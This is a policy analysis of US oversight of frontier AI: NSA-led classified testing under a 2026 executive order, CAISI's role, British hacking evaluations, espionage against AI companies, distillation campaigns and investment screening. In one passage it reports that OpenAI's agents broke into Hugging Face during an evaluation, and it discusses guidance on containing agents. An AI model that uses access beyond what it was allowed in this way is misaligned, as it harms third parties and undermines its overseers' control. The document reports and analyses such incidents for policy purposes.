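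The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered and, if so, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The company can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

Section 3 of the order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or approval process for new models. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration would have needed a statute to create one lawfully, and the order doesn't rely on any such statute.

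### A developer goes through the process

A hypothetical Californian company, Larkfield, wants to give its new model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public a month later.

- 11 January: Larkfield asks the government whether the model is covered.
- 25 January: the NSA's director decides that it is. The order sets no deadline for an answer, so two weeks is only a guess.
- 30 January: government testers get access, 30 days before the partners do.
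- February: Larkfield and the government agree on the partners, perhaps a bank, an electricity company and a router manufacturer.
- 1 March: the partners receive the model and begin to look for weaknesses in their own systems.
- 1 April: Larkfield releases the model to the public.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, although Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the period as 30 days before publication. The order doesn't specify how long partners should have the model before everyone else, so Larkfield could give them a month, as it does here, or a single day.

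A slow reply from the NSA would leave its testers less time with the model. If it replied on 20 February, they would have nine days unless Larkfield postponed the release. If they found on 27 February that the model could break into the software most hospitals use, they could ask for a delay, but section 3 gives them no power to order one.

Larkfield would still have reason to agree. The ban on licensing does not mention export controls, and Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, considers a covered model a strong candidate for them. The firm also notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies, to make developers report on their models. The president could try to do the same.

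Larkfield could also decline to take part, though it might get the label anyway. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in a post that Breaking Defense quotes, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." His objection is convincing for a model already on sale, because the NSA can buy access like any other customer, but less so for an unreleased model, which the NSA can hardly test unless the company provides a copy.

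### The meaning of "such a determination"

The order is unclear about exactly what the NSA's director decides. It directs the three departments to build the benchmark and "determine the threshold" for a covered model, "sharing such assessments" with developers and researchers as appropriate. The next sentence begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA".

Wilson Sonsini's lawyers take this to mean that the director decides which models are covered. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) gives the same interpretation. In a letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd writes instead that the three departments set the threshold and the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026). Read strictly, the grammar might support a third meaning, that the director sets the threshold,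 since that is the only thing anyone is told to "determine" in the previous sentence.

On the lawyers' reading, one general would be responsible for Larkfield's label. On Budd's reading, the same general would control what the company learns about its score, but the label might come from the three departments together. The lawyers are probably right about the intention, because a threshold has little use unless somebody applies it to particular models, and the list of people to consult suits that job. But another part of section 3 has companies ask "the Federal Government", not the NSA, whether a model is covered. A court is unlikely to settle the matter, because the order expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it.

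### How testing moved towards the NSA

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models before and after release. Two months later, President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security divided the government's tests by subject and level of secrecy.

| Risk | Testers under the October 2024 memorandum | Public arrangements in December 2026 |
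|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI Safety Institute (unclassified), NSA (classified) | CAISI (unclassified), classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute (unclassified), with Energy and Homeland Security helping to plan classified tests | CAISI (unclassified) |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Outside Executive Order 14409 |
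| Models acting on their own | AI Safety Institute | Outside Executive Order 14409, though CAISI has issued guidance |

In November 2024 the institute also set up an interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). It brought the institute's testers together with specialists from the defence department, the nuclear weapons laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Testers could then ask the specialists, for example, whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work.

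CAISI announced more agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of companies to five. According to ExecutiveGov, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking any releases. Another report on the announcement, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, described a "new multi-agency task force", which was probably TRAINS.

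The intelligence agencies were already competing to run the tests. In April, Anthropic had alarmed the White House by announcing that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the danger. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) concluded from plans for an executive order that the administration preferred to have intelligence agencies lead the testing. It also cited a *Washington Post* report that those agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over that role.

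An earlier version of the order asked for 90 days of access. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, telling reporters that he didn't want to do anything that might get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition, called the change to 30 days in the final order a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. If the 90 days had worked in the same way, Larkfield would have had to hand over its model by 1 December 2026, when the model might still have been in training.

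Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, confirms this.

CAISI's role survived because it also rested on the centre's present mission, which the Commerce Department set in 2025. That mission made CAISI the companies' main contact in government and put it in charge of unclassified evaluations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre's web page under its new official name, still listed both duties in late November 2026. The page also says CAISI will cooperate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence community, which was the purpose of TRAINS, but does not make clear whether that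 group still meets.

### A finished framework that nobody published

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the August deadline, and officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss it. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reported that the administration had not released the framework, named the models likely to be covered or said when testing would start.

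Some companies know more than the public. *Politico* reported, according to Campus Technology, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep comparing versions of a model during development, known as A/B testing, without government interference, and the White House accepted this. Smaller developers that were not consulted have to guess what they would be agreeing to.

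Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask which agencies would classify models as security risks, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. A month later, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the framework from Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of presidential power.

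The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who can read it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last of these could determine how early British testers see an American model.

The good reasons for classifying the benchmark don't apply to most of the framework. An attacker would gain nothing from learning how many days the NSA has to reply, which officials hear an appeal or how the government deletes its copy of a model.

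### Did officials tell CAISI to stop publishing?

On 9 June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new order. The *Journal* cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd's letter repeats the claim but cites only the *Journal*, so it doesn't provide independent support.

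CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page study of a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released a summary on 17 July, more than five weeks after the *Journal*'s report. These publications rule out a complete and lasting ban from June, but not a pause that allowed exceptions or applied only to American models.

More evidence came in November from an Associated Press report, reproduced in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The report said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Citing two former government officials, it also said that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, a claim that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) put in its headline. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

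In October the centre still produced guidance on AI incidents with the NSA and CISA and worked with Scale AI on a chemistry test, but it seems to have stopped publishing model assessments. In late November, the assessment of GLM-5.2 was still the one under the news heading on its web page. The most likely explanation is an instruction from above, but there may be others. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs both the centre and the institute. A small office with that much disruption could easily publish less without being told to.

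For American models, the change may also be smaller than it sounds, because most of the 40 or more evaluations CAISI had finished by May were apparently never made public.

### Has the NSA designated a model?

Neither the NSA nor any company appears to have publicly named a covered frontier model by early December 2026. On 27 August the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the NSA had had many conversations with frontier companies and wanted access to all their models. Defense One pointed out that his remarks didn't establish that the early-access programme was working or that any company had provided a model through it. Models may well have been designated in secret, since the order doesn't require anyone to announce designations.

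The government intervened in two releases before the framework was ready. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider release.

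*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these events turned the voluntary scheme into a licensing system in practice, because other companies saw what had happened to Anthropic. The centre is a left-leaning critic of Trump, but others made similar complaints. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the order "de facto" involuntary licensing. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

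Altman's statement is good evidence that companies find it hard to refuse a request. But neither case shows how the framework works, because both came before August. A published procedure might even reduce the pressure, since a company could then distinguish a request under the framework from an improvised demand.

The clearest public example of the NSA assessing AI capabilities since then concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some systems in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed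 hackers*, the NSA also said the discoveries posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but will take time to spread. The agencies didn't identify the affected systems, so a bank's security team can't tell how quickly it needs to replace anything.

### The argument for putting the NSA in charge

Supporters of the NSA's role can argue that hacking is the most urgent danger from frontier models, and that no part of the government knows more about hacking than the NSA. On this view, good tests depend on secrets that the agency can't share, and they have to be fast because companies release new models every few months. Supporters can concede that outside scientists and developers would lose the chance to check the results, but hold that keeping attackers from learning anything useful matters more. They can conclude that the NSA should run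 the tests and decide which models are covered.

The NSA's advantage in expertise is hard to dispute. It employs people to break into well-defended networks, while CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head. But the choice of threshold also depends on things the NSA knows less about. If hospitals need two months to repair their systems, a model that can attack those systems is more dangerous than if they need two days. CISA is better placed to judge that, and Commerce to judge what a delay would cost the company.

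Secrecy helps most when the NSA tests whether a model can find security flaws that the agency has discovered but not disclosed. If the model finds one within an hour, foreign hackers with a similar model will soon find it too, and the agency has an urgent reason to warn the manufacturer. No civilian tester could run that test. Many other hacking tests need no secrets, because testers can build a practice network from commercial products and ordinary security settings.

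Nobody has published evidence about how quickly the NSA works. The order sets no deadline for its decisions, as Wilson Sonsini observes, and testing a company's model on classified computers could involve lengthy security arrangements. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is a rough comparison. Z.ai released the model on 16 June and CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, 22 days later, which would fit within the 30-day window. However, CAISI could download GLM-5.2 because it was an open model.

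The loss of scientific checking matters more than it may appear, because testers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a small test. Suppose the threshold is breaking into seven out of ten practice networks. A model that succeeds on 60 per cent of such networks in the long run should fall short, but by luck it will reach seven or more about 38 per cent of the time. With 100 networks and a threshold of 70, the chance drops below 3 per cent. Outside statisticians would notice immediately if the NSA's benchmark had this problem, but they can't see the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence" when judging AI. Budd argues for publication on more practical grounds, saying that CAISI's findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from insecure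 Chinese models.

Developers may find it just as hard to contest a result. A company that thinks the NSA made mistakes in testing its model needs to know what the testers did, but the order promises to share assessments only "as appropriate". Large companies can employ people with security clearances to read the secret parts, while a start-up may have no cleared staff. The government could reduce this problem by letting a second team, such as CAISI's, repeat a disputed test with its own cleared staff and report only whether it got the same result.

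The argument therefore gives the NSA a strong claim to write and run the tests that use its secrets. It is a much weaker reason to let the agency's director make the final decision on which models are covered, especially as the NSA also wants to use those models. The October guidance on AI incidents shows that the NSA, CAISI and CISA can work together, so a shared decision is at least practical.

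### What Britain published

Britain's AISI has tested similar capabilities and published the results. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It then built harder simulations in consultation with GCHQ's NCSC. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

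Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer models found routes through the network that AISI had not known about.

AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, added that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could avoid a capable security team watching for intruders. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

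Because AISI published this result, readers can question it. The phrase "every completed run", for example, should make a careful reader ask how many runs did not finish and why. Companies can also act on the result. Haigh used the occasion to advise organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't monitor. AISI published enough to allow this without giving attackers a map of the network or the steps the models took.

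Outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have the simulation. But Zero Energy is good evidence that a government can use its intelligence agencies' expertise, keep the dangerous details secret and tell the public how the models performed.

### Risks that a hacking threshold leaves out

A model could be poor at hacking and still help someone make a nerve agent. Such a model would not be a covered frontier model under section 3, so the 30 days of access and the choice of trusted partners would not apply. CAISI could test it under a voluntary agreement, but a bad result would not trigger any part of the order's process.

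DualChem, the chemistry test that CAISI developed with Scale AI, gives some idea of this danger. Its 600 questions cover work that could be harmless or harmful, such as designing and making molecules. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best scored about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. These results are a reason to set a threshold for chemistry too, although a high score on written questions doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon, which also requires ingredients, equipment and practical skill.

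According to Defense One, the White House told developers in August that the framework also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, was about as good at hacking in June 2026 as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had been in February. If that gap of roughly four months is typical, a hacking ability that the NSA finds in a closed American model could be available for download within the same year. A 30-day review can help defenders prepare for such a release but can't prevent it.

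Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began before any release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no trusted partner was waiting for the model. The October guidance deals with such incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists ten voluntary practices, including watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. Section 3 lets a developer ask about a model still under development, but it ties the government's access to a planned release. A company that built a very capable hacking model and used it only on its own computers might never have a reason to offer it for testing.

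## Protecting AI companies from espionage

A company that stores a powerful AI model on its own computers has to protect it from foreign spies. Counterintelligence at an AI company means finding out who is trying to steal its secrets, for whom and how, and then stopping them. Ordinary security can stop some thieves regardless of who they work for. But a thief who works for a foreign state will probably try again with more money and a better plan, so it matters who is behind an attempt.

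### What spies want and how they get it

Model weights are the most valuable thing to steal from an AI company. A thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Weights take up a lot of storage, so a company can slow their theft by limiting outgoing data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Copying that much data out takes just over two days at 10 megabytes a second, but about 231 days if the company limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second.

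Training methods are much easier to carry, since a recipe for mixing training data may fit on a page, and a researcher can memorise it and take it to a rival. A foreign government might also want a company's plans, such as its release dates or its negotiating position with another government, or records of the conversations that officials and defence contractors have had with the company's chatbot.

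Insiders already have access to some of an AI company's secrets. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm* describes the 2024 charges against Linwei Ding. Prosecutors said he had uploaded 500 files from his work laptop, many containing trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers, and that a Chinese technology company was secretly paying him $14,800 a month. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which under US law requires intending to benefit a foreign state or knowing that the theft will do so.

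Hackers can steal an AI company's information from the company itself or from its suppliers. In early 2023, a hacker got into a forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The *New York Times* reported the following year that the company had not told the FBI because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no foreign ties. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without a break-in, by collecting the model's answers.

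### What agencies can add

Suppose a consultancy in Singapore offers an engineer at an American AI company $5,000 for a talk about chip clusters. The company can look up the consultancy, but may find only a respectable website. The FBI may recognise the phone number from an earlier case, and the NSA may have intercepted a Chinese intelligence officer discussing the engineer by name. The FBI can then visit the engineer and explain who is really paying. OpenAI's executives had no such help in 2023 when they decided that a hacker who had breached the company was harmless.

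Agencies can also give a company technical signs of an attack, such as the addresses of servers that a foreign service uses, so that the company's security team can search its logs for them. They can help vet staff to a limited extent. An employer can check references and criminal records. Government investigators can look into foreign contacts and consult secret files, but they normally do so only for people who need a security clearance.

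Few people at AI companies hold security clearances, because a government body has to sponsor each one and, with rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify. A cleared head of security might learn that a server belongs to a foreign intelligence service but be unable to tell an uncleared engineer why she must block it. Agencies can reduce this problem by sharing the server's address in an unclassified note that omits how they found it, though an engineer may not treat an unexplained address as urgent.

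Companies have their own reasons to be wary of cooperating with the agencies. Anthropic spent much of 2026 in disputes with the government, and the NSA wants to use the models it would be helping to protect. A company that gives the FBI its logs may also be handing over evidence of its own mistakes, and the Justice Department has a task force for cases involving AI.

### The recorder behind the television

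On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that OpenAI used its own models to trace the device to an employee and then went to the FBI. On 9 October, agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025.

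According to the complaint described in the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), cameras showed the employee near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. OpenAI then added a camera inside the room, which filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. Security staff found a similar device that day in a bag with his wallet, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Someone had also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build and hide a recorder.

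No court has ruled on these allegations. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The complaint does not accuse him of spying for anyone, as The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data.

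The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that prosecutors later alleged, in a filing of 23 November, that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and his phone held a photograph of a confidential "strategic partnership" document. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which follows the *Financial Times*, puts the total at more than 160 hours and says he made the recordings over three weeks in September. OpenAI found the device about two days after it was installed, but if the prosecutors are right, the company had missed most of the recording.

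The Saudi connection is harder to judge. Prosecutors say Alfozan searched for internal information about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials and was in contact with the Saudi communications minister. They also say a member of the royal family urged him to leave for a Saudi AI programme. But Freedom Bunker's *‘Once He Leaves, The Case Is Over’* (2026) notes that prosecutors did not allege this person told him to plant the device. Alfozan was well known in Saudi technology circles, and the minister attended a round table he hosted, so some of these contacts may have been ordinary. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

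In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, but the charge remained the same.

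The next day, the government asked a court to send Alfozan back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. His trial was set for 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to ask for a delay.

Clayton drew broader conclusions much earlier. In the Justice Department's announcement of 13 October, he said that the case "underscores why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative" and shows the importance of Trump's creation of the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads. Three days later, he told CNBC that the incident "shows the lengths that people will go" to overtake the United States or stay close to it, Frudd reported for the *Epoch Times*.

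Both remarks suggest a foreign motive that the complaint doesn't allege. FBI director Kash Patel was more careful in the same announcement and used the word "allegedly". Clayton may have seen intelligence that prosecutors could not use in court, but the public can't know that, and many listeners will assume that an intelligence chief knows more than he can say.

### Nationality is poor evidence

Refusing to hire Saudis would protect AI companies poorly against Saudi espionage, though some might consider it because of Alfozan, who was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to Antena 3. At Twitter, such a ban would not have stopped Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee and American citizen whom a jury convicted in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. It would have kept out his colleague Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi whom prosecutors also accused and who left the country before they could charge him.

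If two of a company's 1,000 foreign employees are spies, removing all 1,000 would catch both but also remove 998 people who have done nothing wrong. The company would also lose much of its talent. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States.

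US law bars most employers from dismissing or rejecting people because of their national origin, with exceptions for some national security jobs. The government's own campaign against economic espionage, the China Initiative, raised concerns about bias. The Justice Department began it in 2018 and brought several cases against scientists that failed. It ended the programme in 2022, after its own review found that the name and the grouping of cases had contributed to a perception of bias.

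Behaviour is a better guide to espionage risk than nationality. A company can ask why any employee is looking behind televisions in rooms he has no reason to enter. Undisclosed payments from a foreign government to any employee also deserve attention.

### Copying by Chinese developers

The best-documented foreign effort to take American AI capabilities relies on distillation, or training one model on another's answers, which doesn't require a spy inside the company. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of doing this on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of surrogate accounts. *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that he promised to share information about the campaigns with American companies.

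Five months later the NSA, CISA and FBI published a detailed warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", to get round geographic restrictions. Their software switched to another route when an American company blocked one.

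Intelligence agencies can help by combining companies' reports of suspicious customers with intercepted communications. Anthropic can see when a suspicious customer leaves its own service, but not when the same customer moves to Google's. The companies could share this information without the government, but they couldn't add the intercepts.

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. That is a much weaker accusation than saying the government directed it, since a government can know what its companies are doing without having asked for it.

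The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy is more doubtful. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. A small amount of good data can still improve a model a lot, but DeepSeek's published designs and its apparent use of Blackwell chips suggest that it also did a lot of expensive work of its own.

The Chinese companies probably differed widely in how much they copied. In February 2026 Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that American politicians mention most. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders can't check its logs. China's foreign ministry called the American accusations groundless, according to *Trump administration vows crackdown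 on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* in The New Indian Express.

Closing accounts may not be enough in future. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) describes buying conversations from third parties as harder to stop. For example, a developer could buy an app's records of its users' legitimate conversations with Claude, and Anthropic would see nothing unusual.

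Copying a model's answers gives a rival some of its abilities but not its weights. Neither the US government nor any leading American developer appears to have announced that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The lack of an announcement is only modest reassurance, because a careful thief might leave no sign.

### Security levels for model weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, proposed a scale of protection for model weights.

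| Security level | Attackers that a company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals making a modest effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is a strong reason to involve those agencies, because companies can't get that protection elsewhere.

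Companies and governments have since adopted parts of the scale. Google used it in February 2025 to recommend protection for models with particular dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data, but did not claim these measures would stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published that July, calls for protection against insiders and non-state hackers, roughly level 3. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but doesn't set a security level.

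The American government has mostly offered AI companies help with security. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the defence department, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies were to work with developers to guard against hackers and insider threats. The controls due under the White House Accord are meant to contain models, not to prevent theft.

RAND's scale also covers only weights. A company at level 5 could still have a recorder behind the television.

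### A company that declines the advice

Suppose the FBI warns Larkfield, the invented Californian developer, that a Chinese service wants to steal its model weights. The bureau recommends that Larkfield limit outgoing data, require two people to approve any copying of the weights, and move three researchers with relatives in China to other work. Larkfield takes the first two steps but declines the third because it has no evidence against the researchers and its lawyers fear a discrimination claim.

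If the government takes no further action, the FBI has only given advice. If the defence department then writes into a contract that only US citizens may work on the version it buys, Larkfield faces an openly stated condition. It can work out what compliance would cost and, if it prefers, give up that contract and keep its other customers.

Suppose Larkfield is waiting for an export licence. An official who has seen the FBI's list asks in passing, without making any threat, whether the company has "resolved the personnel issue". The licence usually takes a month, but three months go by, perhaps because of a backlog, and Larkfield moves the researchers. The FBI's advice has become a condition of doing business, although no official has written a rule or made a decision that Larkfield could challenge.

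Keeping the FBI's advice entirely away from licensing officials would prevent this but go too far, because Commerce has an obvious reason to ask about the security of the weights if Larkfield wants to install its model in a data centre abroad. A published requirement, such as level 4 protection for any weights held overseas, would let Larkfield know in advance what it must do and dispute it. If the government has evidence against one of the researchers, the FBI can investigate that person. Larkfield would still find it hard to treat the bureau's advice as optional while the head of the intelligence community also leads the government's dealings with AI companies.

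## How intelligence feeds regulatory and commercial decisions

When the Commerce Department decides whether an AI company may sell abroad, it can ask the intelligence agencies who the customer really is. The agencies are only informing the decision if the Commerce official can still lawfully grant the licence after reading their answer; if the official is bound by it, the agencies are making the decision, even if the official signs the form. Outsiders may struggle to tell which is happening, because an official who always chooses to follow the intelligence looks much like one who has to. For foreign purchases of American companies, Congress has written the distinction between informing and making the decision into law.

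### A seat without a vote

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews such purchases for risks to national security. The treasury secretary chairs it, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) counts nine voting members, including the secretaries of commerce, defence and state. Under 50 U.S.C. 4565 (reproduced in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*), the DNI is a "nonvoting, ex officio member" who "shall serve no policy role on the Committee, other than to provide analysis".

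The DNI must carry out a "thorough analysis of any threat to the national security of the United States" from the deal, and has 30 days after the committee accepts the parties' notice. The analysis must include the views of the relevant intelligence agencies and identify gaps in what they have collected. The committee must run its process in a way that keeps the analysis "independent, objective" and consistent with the agencies' professional standards.

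A purchase might also affect the intelligence agencies' own operations, for example if the NSA uses the company's software. The DNI can report such effects to the committee in an assessment separate from the threat analysis, so that members can distinguish them from concerns about foreign spies. When the case is over, the committee sends the threat analysis to the intelligence committees of Congress.

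ODNI's 2022 directive, *Intelligence Community Support to the Committee on Foreign Investment*, sets out how intelligence agencies support the committee. A group on the DNI's staff combines the agencies' views into one assessment. The FBI leads their search for unreported purchases. If the committee approves a deal with conditions, the agencies keep collecting information on the buyer.

### A foreign fund bids for Larkfield

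Suppose Brennick, a fictional investment fund in Luxembourg, offers to buy 60 per cent of Larkfield, the fictional Californian AI developer. The DNI's 30 days begin when the committee accepts the notice.

Analysts find that a fifth of Brennick's money comes from a trading company that likely answers to China's Ministry of State Security. They have moderate confidence in this, and they haven't been able to identify two of the fund's smaller investors. The DNI reports all of it to the committee by day 30 but may not recommend blocking the sale.

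The committee has to weigh the threat together with the company's vulnerabilities and the consequences for national security. A hostile investor is much less dangerous if Larkfield keeps its model weights where no shareholder can reach them, so the committee has to check whether it does. The consequences depend on what a hostile actor could do with the model and on what Larkfield sells to the defence department. Other members know more about the vulnerabilities and consequences than the DNI does.

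The committee must finish its review by day 45 and can then spend up to another 45 days on an investigation. Treasury might negotiate conditions that bar Brennick from the weights and training code and require an outside monitor to check compliance. If Commerce thinks the conditions are enough and Defence doesn't, the members who support an alternative must justify it in writing. The committee can refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to announce a decision. The process takes at most 105 days, or 120 if the committee extends the investigation in extraordinary circumstances.

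The president can block the purchase only after finding credible evidence that the buyer might harm national security and that other laws are inadequate. Courts can't review that finding. But in a 2014 case about Chinese-owned wind farms near a Navy site, a federal appeals court ruled that the government must show a buyer the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Brennick could therefore dispute an error in its public accounts, but not a classified intercept, which the government wouldn't have to show it.

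The DNI's analysis may well be the most influential document in the case. The members can still clear the sale, attach conditions or send it to the president, and an official must answer for each of those choices.

### Should the same limit apply to the Super Intelligence Force?

The statute restricts the DNI only in investment cases, so it doesn't stop Clayton from leading the Super Intelligence Force. If Brennick made its offer now, Clayton would have no policy role in screening the purchase on Tuesday, but could lead a discussion of Larkfield's safety controls on Wednesday. Scott Bessent, who chairs the investment committee as treasury secretary and belongs to the force, could attend both meetings.

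The statute doesn't explain why Congress limited the DNI's role, but the text suggests two reasons. Someone who wants to block a deal may come to overestimate the danger the buyer poses. Letting the DNI vote would also give the threat extra weight relative to the other factors the committee has to consider.

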